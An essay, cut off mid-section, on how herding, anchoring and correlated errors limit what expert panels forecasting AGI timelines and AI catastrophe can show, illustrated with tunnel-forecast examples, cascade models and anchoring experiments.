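# Herding and independence in expert judgments about AI risk

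## What independence means and why AI risk depends on expert panels

Forecasts of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) estimate when machines will match or overtake people at most kinds of work, and how much harm they may do. Most of these estimates come from asking AI researchers, economists, policy specialists, and generalists with a good record of predicting other things. An organiser collects the answers and reports one figure for the group, usually the median, which has as many answers above it as below.

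People usually consult a group because individual mistakes tend to cancel out, but mistakes cancel only to the extent that they differ. If forty experts all rely on the same mistaken study, asking all forty adds nothing to asking one, and their agreement makes the mistake look better supported than it is. The value of a panel's answer therefore depends on how its members formed their views as well as on how much they know.

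### Why the numbers rest on opinion

Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. An insurer pricing a driver's policy, for example, counts past accidents among similar drivers. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that human extinction caused by AI has no usable reference class. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents with mass deaths. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these bears on the central unknowns, which are whether anyone will build superintelligent AI and whether people would lose control of it.

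Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, worked through the candidate reference classes and regards the result as a non-speculative case for concern. The starting probability of extinction by 2070 from artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI as capable as people across the board) ranges from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on which classes one uses and how one combines them. Choosing which classes to use is still a matter of opinion.

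Researchers can sometimes use theory to estimate the risk of an event that has never been observed. Astronomers have never seen a civilisation-ending asteroid strike, but they have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from the relation between an asteroid's size and how often asteroids of that size arrive. The nearest equivalent for AI is a family of models that project when computing power will reach some estimate of the brain's capacity. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out that estimates of that capacity vary by orders of magnitude, and that modest changes in the biological assumptions can move the predicted date by decades. These models are useful because they make their assumptions explicit, but someone still has to judge what to assume.

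That leaves the forecaster's track record. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argue that an expert's intuition can be trusted only if the environment is regular enough to offer valid cues and the expert has had the chance to learn them. Neonatal nurses meet both conditions because they see many sick infants and soon find out which ones had infections. But professionals who make long-term judgments get feedback that is "delayed, sparse, and ambiguous". Kahneman and Klein cite Philip Tetlock's study of political forecasting, in which highly educated specialists made no better long-range forecasts than untrained newspaper readers.

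AI forecasters are in a worse position than Tetlock's specialists, whose predictions could eventually be checked against events. Sarma and colleagues note that nobody could yet score forecasts of AGI when they wrote, because AGI had not arrived. They also cite an analysis of 95 earlier predictions of AI's arrival, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

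Short-range forecasts can be scored within a few years, but the scores may be little help in judging long-range ones. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compared people who expected human-level AI by 2030 with people who expected it later. The two groups did about equally well on questions about 2025, so the results gave no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

Rare disasters raise a further difficulty, because a good general forecasting record cannot settle whether someone's estimate of a very small risk is much too high. Narayanan and Kapoor illustrate this with two imaginary forecasters who know the true probability of every event they are asked about, except that one never gives an answer below 1% and so would overstate a one-in-a-million danger ten-thousandfold. Suppose the two answer separate sets of questions and an organiser grades them by the Brier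 score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure of seeing the better forecaster ahead. If both answered the same questions, the number would fall to about a hundred thousand by a rough calculation, which is still far more than a forecaster could expect to answer.

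### The panels and what they ask

Much of the evidence on what experts think about AI risk comes from four exercises. The research group AI Impacts surveys people who have published in leading AI venues about AI's progress and dangers. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and superforecasters, who are generalists with top records in past forecasting tournaments, spend months trying to change each other's minds. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) collects forecasts every month from AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and high-performing forecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues had 272 experts rate 24 AI risks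 by the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and may revise their answers after seeing a summary of the group's.

The questions vary across these exercises. In a timeline question, experts estimate when a named event will happen, or how likely it is by a given year, so the answer depends on the event chosen. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, when it is widely deployed, and when it measurably changes the economy or national security. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may therefore both be right.

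*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reproduces an AI Impacts question about the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The question has no deadline, so two people who agree about the risk can give very different numbers if one is thinking of the next thirty years and the other of the next thousand.

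Saeri and colleagues asked experts how severe the harm would be over a five-year horizon, and had them spread their probability over a scale from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). More than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss counts as catastrophic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may have focused on one kind of harm and neglected others, or imagined different routes to the same level. Extinction is far beyond the threshold for level 5, so an expert can, without contradiction, assign a high probability to "catastrophic" and a tiny one to extinction.

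So a comparison between two panels has to begin with the questions each one answered, and an expert's errors on one type of question need not carry over to another. For example, an expert may predict dates that are far too early but still make sensible judgments about harm.

### Five guesses at one date

To illustrate the main terms, suppose that in 2010 five engineers each guess when a planned rail tunnel will open, and it opens in 2030. The middle column shows their guesses if each worked alone from different information. The right-hand column shows their guesses if all five had read the same geological survey, which made the rock look softer than it was and so made every guess six years earlier.

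| Engineer | Separate information | Same faulty survey |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2021 | 2015 |
| B | 2026 | 2020 |
| C | 2032 | 2026 |
| D | 2035 | 2029 |
| E | 2039 | 2033 |
| Median | 2032 | 2026 |

When the engineers work from separate information, they miss by about six years on average, some early and some late, but the median misses by only two. Their errors are independent if knowing one engineer's error, such as that A was nine years early, doesn't help you predict another's. When they all use the faulty survey, the median is four years early, and knowing A's error does help you predict B's. Adding more engineers who use the same survey would not make the median more accurate.

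Error correlation measures how consistently experts err in the same direction on the same questions, from 0 (unrelated errors) to 1 (identical errors). Calculating it requires a series of questions with known answers, and the largest questions about AI have no known answers.

Independence in this sense concerns errors, not opinions. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013) illustrate this with a jury in *Independent Opinions?*. If two jurors are any good, one juror's "guilty" makes the other's more likely, because both are responding to what the defendant did. Competent judges should therefore agree more often than chance. Their errors stop being independent when they share some other influence. If sunny weather puts all the jurors in a forgiving mood, one juror's verdict helps predict another's even for someone who already knows the truth about the defendant.

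Calibration is a different property, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. An engineer who gives each of fifty tunnels an 80% chance of opening on time is well calibrated if about forty do. Good calibration does not guarantee independence, since five engineers can each be well calibrated overall and still be wrong about the same tunnels.

Anchoring occurs when a number or scenario that people have already seen pulls their later estimates toward it. Kahneman and Klein give the example of people estimating the average price of a German car. Some are first asked whether it is more or less than $100,000, others whether it is more or less than $30,000. The two groups' estimates can be expected to differ by as much as $35,000, half the gap between the anchors. People who hear the high figure think of Mercedes and BMWs, while those who hear the low one think of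 Volkswagens, so the groups average over different cars. A questionnaire that asked the engineers "before or after 2020?" could pull all five guesses in the same direction, even though the engineers never spoke to each other.

Herding means moving a stated judgment towards what others say, further than those people's evidence warrants. If E hears C's date, learns that C has seen a report from the drilling site, and moves from 2039 to 2035, E is responding to evidence and isn't herding. It would be herding if E moved only to avoid being the odd one out, and the panel would then lose whatever E knew.

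### Four reasons why experts agree

Experts may agree because they have the same sound evidence. A team of doctors who all read an accurate test should reach the same diagnosis. Their agreement is a good sign, though it is weaker evidence than the number of doctors suggests. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that members of many expert panels learn about the facts only through a shared body of evidence. Adding members then makes it clearer what the evidence suggests but does not improve the evidence itself.

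The experts may instead have the same flawed evidence. Dietrich and Spiekermann describe doctors who give a woman a pregnancy test that returns a rare false negative. Each doctor reasons well, but all of them are wrong. Experts can share evidence in this way without reading the same documents. In *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, Broomell and Budescu (2009) modeled the correlation between judges mathematically using five factors, including the weight each judge gives to each cue and how reliably the judge applies it. The correlation among the cues themselves proved central. For example, if one AI forecaster follows benchmark scores (results on standard tests of AI systems) and another follows company announcements that mostly report those scores, they are using largely the same material, even though they may feel that they are not.

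Experts can also agree because they copy one another. Dietrich and Spiekermann mention the extreme case, in which most people follow one opinion leader and the majority is no wiser than that leader. Copying can be rational for the person who does it. *Learning from Experts* (2008), a survey of economic models, describes a model by Scharfstein and Stein in which experts speak in turn and want to look able. In this model, able experts all observe the same thing, while less able ones observe unrelated things. An expert who contradicts the previous speaker therefore risks looking incompetent, so the second expert may repeat the first one's message and withhold what he or she privately knows.

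Finally, a panel may consist of people who were drawn to it by a shared outlook, even if they did not copy each other or read the same things. Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that people often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that the forecasting community overlaps with effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI risk. They infer that estimates of catastrophe are too high. They base this on people's likely motives rather than on measurement, and the bias could run the other way, since a career in building AI could just as well attract people who think it safe. In either case, selection can tilt a whole panel in one direction. Sarma and colleagues add that AI companies and forecasting communities share social networks and incentives, which can produce correlated errors.

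Any real panel probably contains some of each, and the remedies differ. Blind elicitation, collecting each expert's judgment before they see anyone else's, stops panel members from copying one another during the exercise. It doesn't correct errors they share because they all read the same faulty survey last year, or bias in who accepted the invitation.

### What agreement and disagreement can prove

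Suppose two of the engineers publish the same date, 2026. A reader cannot tell whether one copied the other or both trusted the faulty survey. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026), which models organisations made up of people and AI agents, shows formally that the public record of two participants can look the same whether they share a private error or one follows the other. Telling these cases apart requires a record of each participant's first judgment and of when each saw the other's. Without that record, we can only guess whether experts who agree are herding.

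Disagreement does not prove independence either. The engineers with the faulty survey still differ by up to eighteen years, exactly as much as the engineers without it, so that spread is not a sign of independent thinking. *Dealing with Expert Bias in Collective Decision-Making* (2021) uses the word "polarized" for groups made up of disagreeing clusters of similar experts. Twenty people in two such clusters may offer little more than two opinions between them. Sarma and colleagues observe that in AI, people with similar training who work in the same organisations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Their disagreement shows that they weigh the data differently, but the data may still be unsound, in which case both sides may be off in the same direction.

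Researchers can detect copying within a panel by looking at its members' first judgments. But they need an outcome to check those judgments against before they can tell whether the members' shared evidence is sound, and there is no outcome yet for AGI or an AI catastrophe. Anyone assessing these panels has to rely on indirect signs, such as who took part and what they had already read.

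## How shared errors limit what a large panel can know

Organisers who want a more reliable forecast often recruit more experts. The more strongly the experts' errors correlate, the less this helps, and the effect is larger than most people would guess.

### What an average gains from more experts

Suppose n experts estimate the same quantity, and each estimate is the truth plus an error. Suppose also that every error has the same variance, s² (the average squared distance from the mean), and every pair of errors has the same correlation, r. Assume for now that each expert's errors average zero over many questions.

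The variance of a sum equals the sum of the separate variances plus the covariance of every ordered pair. Here there are n variances of s² each and n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with covariance r·s². Taking the average means dividing the sum by n, which divides its variance by n²:

variance of the average = [n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²] / n² = s²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The same expression can be written as r·s² + (1 − r)s²/n. The second term shrinks towards zero as the panel grows, but the first doesn't depend on n, so the variance of the experts' average cannot fall below r·s² however many take part.

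The average of m fully independent experts would have variance s²/m. Setting that equal to the expression above and solving for m gives the effective number of experts:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces this correction to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. As n grows, the effective number approaches a limit of 1/r.

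| Experts on the panel | Effective number at r = 0.1 | Effective number at r = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.3 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 7.7 | 3.1 |
| 300 | 9.7 | 3.3 |
| No limit | 10 | 3.33 |

At a correlation of 0.1, 300 experts are worth fewer than ten independent ones, and at 0.3 they are worth little more than three. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) rearranges the formula behind these figures to find how many judgments a chosen effective number requires. At a correlation of 0.1, nine experts are worth five independent ones and 81 are worth nine, but no panel of any size is worth ten.

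If individual forecasts of a date have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of ten years, the average of 300 independent forecasts has a standard deviation of about seven months. If the forecasts' errors are correlated at r = 0.3, it is five and a half years. Clemen and Winkler found in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (1985) that the value of each further source can drop very rapidly when sources depend on one another.

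Correlations of this size are typical of human crowds. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) gives a usual range of 0.1 to 0.3 between members, citing a 2014 study by Mannes and colleagues.

The derivation also assumed no constant bias. Scott Page, who studies collective decisions at the University of Michigan, writes the crowd's expected squared error as squared bias + variance/n + covariance × (n − 1)/n. If experts as a group tend to give dates five years too early, that error stays in the average whatever the values of n and r. The effective number therefore describes the best case, in which the panel has no overall bias.

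### Why one question cannot reveal the correlation

Error correlation describes a pattern across questions. Suppose two engineers each forecast the opening of five tunnels, and all five have since opened. Their errors in years, with early guesses negative, are:

| Tunnel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer A | −4 | −2 | 0 | +2 | +4 |
| Engineer B | −2 | −4 | +4 | 0 | +2 |

Each engineer's errors average zero and have a variance of 8. Multiplying the two errors for each tunnel and averaging the products gives a covariance of 4.8, so r is 4.8/8, or 0.6. If B had guessed a date three years later for every tunnel, r would still be 0.6, because the calculation subtracts each engineer's average error first. Page's formula therefore needs a separate term for bias.

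For a larger panel, researchers compute r for every pair and average the results. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) did this across 1,000 items for a panel of nine AI judges and found that the panel was worth about two independent judges. For probability forecasts, Spiro defines the error as the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't.

A single question gives only one error per expert, which is too little to measure how strongly their errors are correlated. Each answer is the sum of the true date, the error all the experts share, and the expert's individual error. The experts would give the same answers if the true date were six years earlier and the shared error pushed their answers six years later. The spread of their answers reflects only their individual errors, and the expected variance of the answers in a large panel is about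 (1 − r)s². A margin of error computed from that spread therefore leaves out the shared error, which adding more experts cannot reduce.

r can be high even when experts don't copy one another. Suppose an event has an 80% chance of happening, two forecasters separately say 80%, and it doesn't happen. Both miss by 0.8 in the same direction. Some of the correlation measured on resolved questions comes from shared bad luck like this, and how much depends on how predictable the questions were.

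So a value of r applies only to a particular set of people and questions. For forecasts of AGI or an AI catastrophe, r has to be estimated from other questions that have already resolved, and its true value for the AI forecasts could be well outside the range of 0.1 to 0.3.

### When losing spread does harm

A separate piece of arithmetic applies even to a single question, provided its answer is known. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, give it in the form that Page made popular:

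(group average − truth)² = average of (each answer − truth)² − average of (each answer − group average)²

The group's squared error equals the average individual squared error minus the spread of the answers. This holds for any set of numbers, so the group's squared error can never exceed the individual average. *Prediction diversity and selective attention in the wisdom of crowds* (2020) points out that most members may still beat the group. Even in an experiment where the collective estimate of a paper strip was highly accurate, 15% of the individual estimates were better.

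If the average individual error stays the same, the identity implies that a group gets worse when its members' answers move closer together. As Becker and colleagues explain, that error usually changes too, so the identity alone doesn't prove that convergence makes a group worse, though people often read it that way. The five engineers in the earlier example worked from separate information and guessed 2021, 2026, 2032, 2035 and 2039 for a tunnel that opened in 2030, an average of 2030.6. The table gives the three quantities in squared years, first for their original guesses and then for several ways they might converge.

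| What the engineers do | Average individual squared error | Spread | Group's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep their own guesses | 41.40 | 41.04 | 0.36 |
| All move halfway to the group average | 10.62 | 10.26 | 0.36 |
| All move halfway to A's guess of 2021 | 27.90 | 10.26 | 17.64 |
| All adopt A's guess | 81.00 | 0 | 81.00 |

Moving towards the average helps the group's members without making the group's estimate worse. Moving halfway towards A removes exactly as much spread but pulls the group average more than four years early, so the harm comes from where people converge. Judging a discussion by whether its participants improved can also mislead. In the third row, individual error fell by a third because errors on the late side shrank, even though the engineers were following someone who was nine years out.

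Discussion can make a group's average estimate more accurate while making its vote less accurate. Becker and colleagues imagine a team choosing between buying software for $100,000 and building it, when building would in fact cost less. Discussion lowers the team's average estimate of the building cost from $132,500 to $120,000, which is nearer the truth. Yet the vote for buying rises from 60% to 80%, because two members' estimates cross $100,000. A survey that reports the share of experts above some threshold can mislead in the same way.

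### Information cascades

The engineers in the table could all see A's number. The economists Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch showed in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992) that a sequence of sensible decisions can also lead people to converge on a wrong answer. Abhijit Banerjee published a related model the same year.

In the simplest version, people choose in turn between two options that are equally likely to be right. Each has a private piece of evidence, or signal, and hears the earlier choices but not the evidence behind them. Suppose engineers take turns predicting whether a tunnel will open on time. Each signal is right two times in three, and an engineer whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin.

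The first engineer has only a private signal and follows it, so everyone can infer that signal from the answer. If the second engineer's signal agrees, the second gives the same answer. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel and the second engineer flips a coin to choose.

Now suppose the first two engineers have both said yes and the third engineer's signal points to no. If yes is the right answer, the chance of two yeses is 2/3 × 5/6, or 5/9. (The 5/6 is the 2/3 chance that the second signal is right plus half of the 1/3 chance that it is wrong.) If no is right, the chance is 1/3 × 2/3, or 2/9. Two yeses therefore make the odds 5 to 2 in favour of yes. The third engineer's signal halves those odds to 5 to 4, which still favours yes, so the third engineer says yes whichever way the signal points.

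The fourth engineer learns nothing new from that answer, so they are in the same position as the third and also say yes, as does everyone after them. This is an information cascade, in which each person's best choice no longer depends on their own evidence. If the first two engineers had disagreed, their answers would have cancelled out and the third would have been in the same position as the first.

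After two engineers, the chance of a right cascade is 5/9, the chance of a wrong one is 2/9, and the chance of no cascade is 2/9. If there is none, the next pair faces the same odds, so a cascade eventually starts, and it settles on the wrong answer with probability 2/7, or about 29%. A lone engineer would be wrong 33% of the time, so hearing from an endless line of predecessors reduces the chance of error by less than five percentage points.

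A majority vote among three engineers who answer separately is right 74% of the time, compared with 71% for the cascade. With eleven voters the majority is right 88% of the time, and with 101 it is wrong only about three times in ten thousand. The people in the cascade had all of this evidence between them, but almost none of it reached the others. If they had announced their signals as well as their choices, a long enough run of contrary evidence would have corrected an early mistake.

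The order in which people speak also matters. Two early signals for yes can leave everyone saying yes, however many later signals favor no. In their review of the theory, *Information Cascades and Social Learning*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues (2021) also stress that cascades rest on so little evidence that a modest public disclosure can break them. A long-standing consensus may therefore collapse quickly without anyone having learned very much.

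The two-option model fits yes-or-no judgments about AI better than forecasts of a probability or a date. Bikhchandani and colleagues explain that cascades usually do not occur when people can adjust their answers slightly, because every answer then reflects some private evidence. Banerjee's model is an exception because people in it are rewarded only for an exact match, which gives them a reason to repeat a predecessor's number. Forecasters who answer "10%" or "2030" because those figures are already in circulation may behave somewhat like this. A milder version is probably more common, in which later answers still reflect some private evidence, but less and less of it.

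### Reputation and prizes

Economists often call cascades herding. In a stricter sense, herding means moving further than the evidence warrants. Cascades don't meet that definition, because each person in a cascade reasons correctly and wants only to be right. Concern for reputation can produce herding in the stricter sense.

Scharfstein and Stein's *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990) introduced the model of experts who repeat one another to look competent, using managers choosing investments as the experts. Moreno de Barreda's *Reputational Herding* (2011) sums up the managers' motive as "share the blame", because a manager who fails alongside others may look unlucky rather than incompetent.

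Scharfstein and Stein thought managers would herd to protect their reputations only if able managers' errors were correlated. Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, found that this correlation is necessary only in a special case. Suppose an investment initially looks slightly more likely to succeed than to fail, and the first manager's decision to invest reveals good news. If a second manager has equally strong bad news, the two cancel out, and the second manager still thinks success is more likely. Observers will credit whoever turns out to have read the situation correctly, so the second manager does better to act as if the news were good.

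The same pull exists with only one forecaster. In *The strategy of professional forecasting* (2006), Ottaviani and Sørensen analyse a forecaster whose audience judges talent by comparing the forecast with the outcome. If the audience takes the forecast at face value, the forecaster gains by moving it towards what everyone already expected. A sensible audience allows for this, so in equilibrium the forecasts are not biased towards that expectation, but they are less precise.

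Prizes for the best forecast discourage herding. A forecaster who wins by agreeing with the crowd has to share the prize, so contestants give their private evidence more weight than it deserves. *Forecasters' Objectives and Strategies* (2015) adds that the most accurate forecaster gets far more public attention than the runner-up, which rewards bold outliers. The evidence on financial and economic forecasters that Ottaviani and Sørensen cite favours the contest theory, since unusually high forecasts tended to be too high and unusually low ones too low.

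Exaggeration can even help the group. *The Wisdom of Competitive Crowds* models forecasters who compete for a prize, each with a private signal and a signal they all share. They overstate their private information, and their average is more accurate than if they had all been truthful.

It is hard to say which incentive is stronger among AI experts. Both theories assume that an outcome eventually shows who was right. AGI forecasts have no such outcome yet, so an audience can judge forecasters only by their credentials, their arguments and their resemblance to other respected people. Judging by resemblance presumably favours conformity, but bold predictions attract attention long before anyone can check them. Anonymous answers should weaken both incentives, at least for experts who have not already published a forecast.

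### Is it rational to defer to people who know more?

An expert who wants the best personal estimate can reasonably move towards better-informed colleagues. This becomes a problem when an organiser averages the panel's estimates, because averaging doesn't cancel out the errors that experts have picked up from each other.

Suppose 300 experts each estimate a date from their own research, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of ten years. They can also read a public report that is as reliable as any one expert's research, with an error unrelated to theirs. Every expert should read the report, because giving it the same weight as their own research minimizes their expected error, cutting its standard deviation from ten years to about seven.

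If all 300 experts ignored the report, the error of their average would have a standard deviation of about seven months. Once they have all used it, the standard deviation is five years. Each answer now gives the report half the weight, so half of the report's error remains in the average no matter how many experts there are. The correlation between the experts' errors has risen from 0 to 0.5, and the average of all 300 is only about as accurate as the average of two equally accurate experts with independent errors. This happens even though no expert copied another or changed their estimate more than the evidence warranted.

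An organiser who could see the information behind each forecast would count the shared report once and each piece of private research once. But as *Combining Information from Multiple Forecasters* (2017) explains, any weight given to a forecast applies to both its shared and private information, so a weighted average cannot separate them. Some methods try to correct for this afterwards, such as extremizing, which pushes an averaged probability away from 50%.

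The conflict also appears in real forecasts. In *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, Da and Huang tracked what users of the website Estimize viewed before predicting company earnings. Users who viewed more public information gave less weight to their own private information, which made individual forecasts more accurate but the consensus less accurate. According to WashU Olin's *Olin research on the wisdom of crowds* (2019), the Estimize consensus beat Wall Street's nearly 57% of the time when users could see one another's estimates, and 64% of the time when they couldn't.

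Deference makes more sense when the leader knows much more than everyone else. In the tunnel queue, suppose the first engineer is right 70% of the time and the rest 67%. The second engineer should defer, and so should all the others, which leaves the queue with one person's evidence and a 70% chance of being right. This is slightly worse than the ordinary cascade and far worse than voting separately. If the leader were right 99% of the time, following would be better than the majority vote of eleven. Bikhchandani and colleagues note that judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority, which kept junior judges from following senior ones.

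Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks (2011), in *The Independence Thesis*, argue that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals a rational one. "Independence" in their title refers to the rules for individuals and the rules for groups, not to errors. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, suggest treating cascades as a problem of cooperation. An engineer who reports a private signal despite the consensus gives up a little accuracy so that later engineers can learn something. Overconfidence can have the same effect by accident. If the second engineer always follows the private signal instead of sometimes tossing a coin, the chance that the queue settles on the right answer rises from 71% to 76%.

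Isolating experts from one another is not valuable in itself, since experts who know nothing can have perfectly independent errors. *Value of independence between experts* argues that no purely formal proof could show that more autonomous experts are more reliable. Whether autonomy helps depends on how the experts reason and on whether they bring different skills and criticisms to the problem.

An organiser can combine private judgment with discussion by asking experts to record a private answer first and revise it later. This preserves the original evidence and still lets the experts learn from one another. Becker and colleagues conclude from earlier experiments that exchanging information is likely to improve numerical estimates if people form their opinions independently beforehand and can all take part equally. But even private first answers will reflect the errors in any report the experts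 have already read.

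## Experiments and professional records on anchoring and herding

A widely read report can lead a whole panel of experts into the same error, and so can a single number, even one that everyone knows is meaningless.

### Anchors that carry no information

Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974) describes the best-known test of anchoring. They spun a wheel numbered from 0 to 100, rigged to stop at 10 or 65, in front of each participant. The participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. The difference between the estimates was 20 points, or 36% of the 55-point difference between the anchors. Psychologists call this ratio the anchoring index. Paying people for accuracy did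 not reduce the effect.

Tversky and Kahneman thought that people start from the anchor and adjust away from it, but stop too soon. They gave school students five seconds to estimate 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8, or the same product written from 8 down to 1. The median estimate was 512 for the rising order and 2,250 for the falling one, both far below the correct answer of 40,320.

That account suits hurried arithmetic but may not explain the wheel experiment. *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model* reports no evidence that people move in one direction away from an anchor. The rival explanation, which Kahneman and Klein illustrate with German cars, is that the anchor changes which examples come to mind. If that is right, knowing that a number is random offers little protection, because the examples it brings to mind are real.

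Anchoring also affects experts working in their own field. In 1987 Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale had estate agents tour a house for sale and read the usual information about it, varying only the asking price. The agents' valuations followed the asking price nearly as closely as those of inexperienced students, whose anchoring index was 48%. Most of the agents denied that the asking price had influenced them. *Real estate list price anchoring and cognitive ability* reports a later experiment in which the index for agents was 67%.

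An asking price carries more information than a number from a wheel, because sellers know things about their houses, so the agents may have been right to give it some weight. The effect also looks much smaller in the market, where buyers compete. Across more than 14,000 home sales, overpricing by 10 to 20% raised the sale price of an average home by only $117 to $163.

In two experiments, legal professionals were given sentencing demands that they had no good reason to follow. *Anchoring effect*, by Mussweiler, Englich and Strack, describes judges who read a criminal case in which a computer science student, playing the prosecutor, demanded a sentence of 12 or 34 months. In *Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006), by the same three psychologists, legal professionals set the prosecutor's demand by throwing dice that the experimenters had loaded, then sentenced a shoplifter. Interest.co.nz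 reports average sentences of 5 months after a throw of 3 and 8 months after a throw of 9. Expertise did not reduce the effect.

| Estimate | Low and high anchor | Gap between the resulting estimates | Anchoring index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estate agents valuing a house | $65,900 and $83,900 | About $7,400 | 41% |
| Judges, after a student's demand | 12 and 34 months | Almost 8 months | About 36% |
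| Legal professionals, after throwing dice | 3 and 9 months | 3 months | 50% |

The large replications cover a narrower set of effects. In the Many Labs project (2014), Richard Klein and colleagues repeated four anchoring questions with 36 samples totalling more than 6,300 people. For one question, participants estimated the distance from San Francisco to New York after being told either that it was more than 1,500 miles or that it was less than 6,000. All four effects replicated and were larger than in the original work. However, most participants were students or online volunteers, and the researchers presented the anchors as facts. The results for judges and estate agents come from much smaller samples.

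Anchoring effects have been less reliable when people merely see a number and are not asked to consider it. Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich reported in 2008 that people would spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17, but David Shanks and colleagues could not reproduce effects of this kind in 2020. Glimpsing a forecast in a headline may therefore have little effect on an AI expert's own estimate. Being asked "before or after 2040?" in a questionnaire probably would influence it, and nothing in the results for judges suggests that knowing the field would prevent this.

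In all of these experiments, the experimenters could measure an anchor's effect because they chose at random who saw which number. An organiser can also randomise the wording of a questionnaire. But most AI experts have already seen the same few published forecasts, and there is no comparable group of experts who haven't, so nobody can say how far those forecasts have moved the whole field.

### What happens when people see one another's answers

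Another person's estimate can act as an anchor, but it may also contain real information. Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011), in *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, tested which matters more. They put 144 students in Zurich into groups of 12 and asked each group six factual questions, such as how many murders Switzerland registered in 2006. Each student sat in a separate cubicle and answered every question five times, earning money for any answer within 40% of the truth. Between rounds, the students saw no one else's answers for two of the questions, the group's average for another two, and everyone's answers for the remaining two.

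When students saw others' answers, their own converged sharply, but the group's error did not fall significantly. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the range of answers. Lorenz and colleagues measured this by counting how many of the 12 answers lay on each side of the truth and taking the smaller count. A perfectly centred group scores 6, and a group whose answers all fall on one side scores 0. Seeing others' answers lowered the score by about one. It also made the students more confident, so someone relying on such a group would see closer agreement and greater confidence without a better collective answer.

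Farrell (2011), in *Social influence benefits the wisdom of individuals in the crowd*, pointed out that the individual students had improved, as Page's identity requires when the spread falls and the group's error stays the same. Rauhut, Lorenz and colleagues (2011), in *Reply to Farrell*, accepted the arithmetic but were concerned about outsiders who have to use the group's answers. Outsiders hear a range of confident opinions and assume the truth lies somewhere in the middle, but that is less likely once the members have influenced one another.

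A policymaker reading a panel's median is in that outsider's position, so the group's error matters most for AI forecasts. The Zurich experiment is weak evidence about that error, because finding no significant change does not prove that there was none. Becker (2018), in *The Network Dynamics Of Social Influence In The Wisdom Of Crowds*, calculated that the experiment was too small to detect the improvement his own model predicted.

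The average that the students saw was also a poor guide. Switzerland registered 198 murders in 2006, but the students' first answers had an arithmetic mean of 838 because a few guesses were enormous. Their geometric mean (the average taken on a logarithmic scale) was 174. Groups that saw only the arithmetic mean still became slightly more accurate, which Lorenz and colleagues attribute to luck, since typical answers were too low and the inflated average happened to move them closer to the true figure.

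### Who is connected to whom, and who gives way

In a much larger experiment, published in 2017, Joshua Becker, Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola recruited 1,360 people online and asked them to estimate quantities such as the number of sweets in a jar or the calories in a plate of food. Everyone answered three times. Most participants belonged to networks of 40, and between answers they saw the average estimate of the people they were connected to. Everyone had the same number of connections in the 13 decentralised networks, while one randomly chosen member of each of the 13 centralised networks had far more than the others. Participants in eight control groups did not see anyone else's estimates.

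| Change from first answer to third | Decentralised networks | Centralised networks | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread (standard deviation) | −43% | −42% | −3% |
| Error of the group's mean | −10% | No reliable change | No significant change |
| Error of the group's median | −12% | No reliable change | No significant change |

The spread of estimates shrank by almost the same amount in both kinds of network, so the loss of spread can't explain why only the decentralised ones improved. In the centralised networks, the result depended on the central person. The error of the group's mean fell by 43% when that person's first estimate pulled the group towards the truth, and rose when it pulled the group away. The change in the group's mean had a correlation of 0.92 with the gap between the central person's first estimate and the group's.

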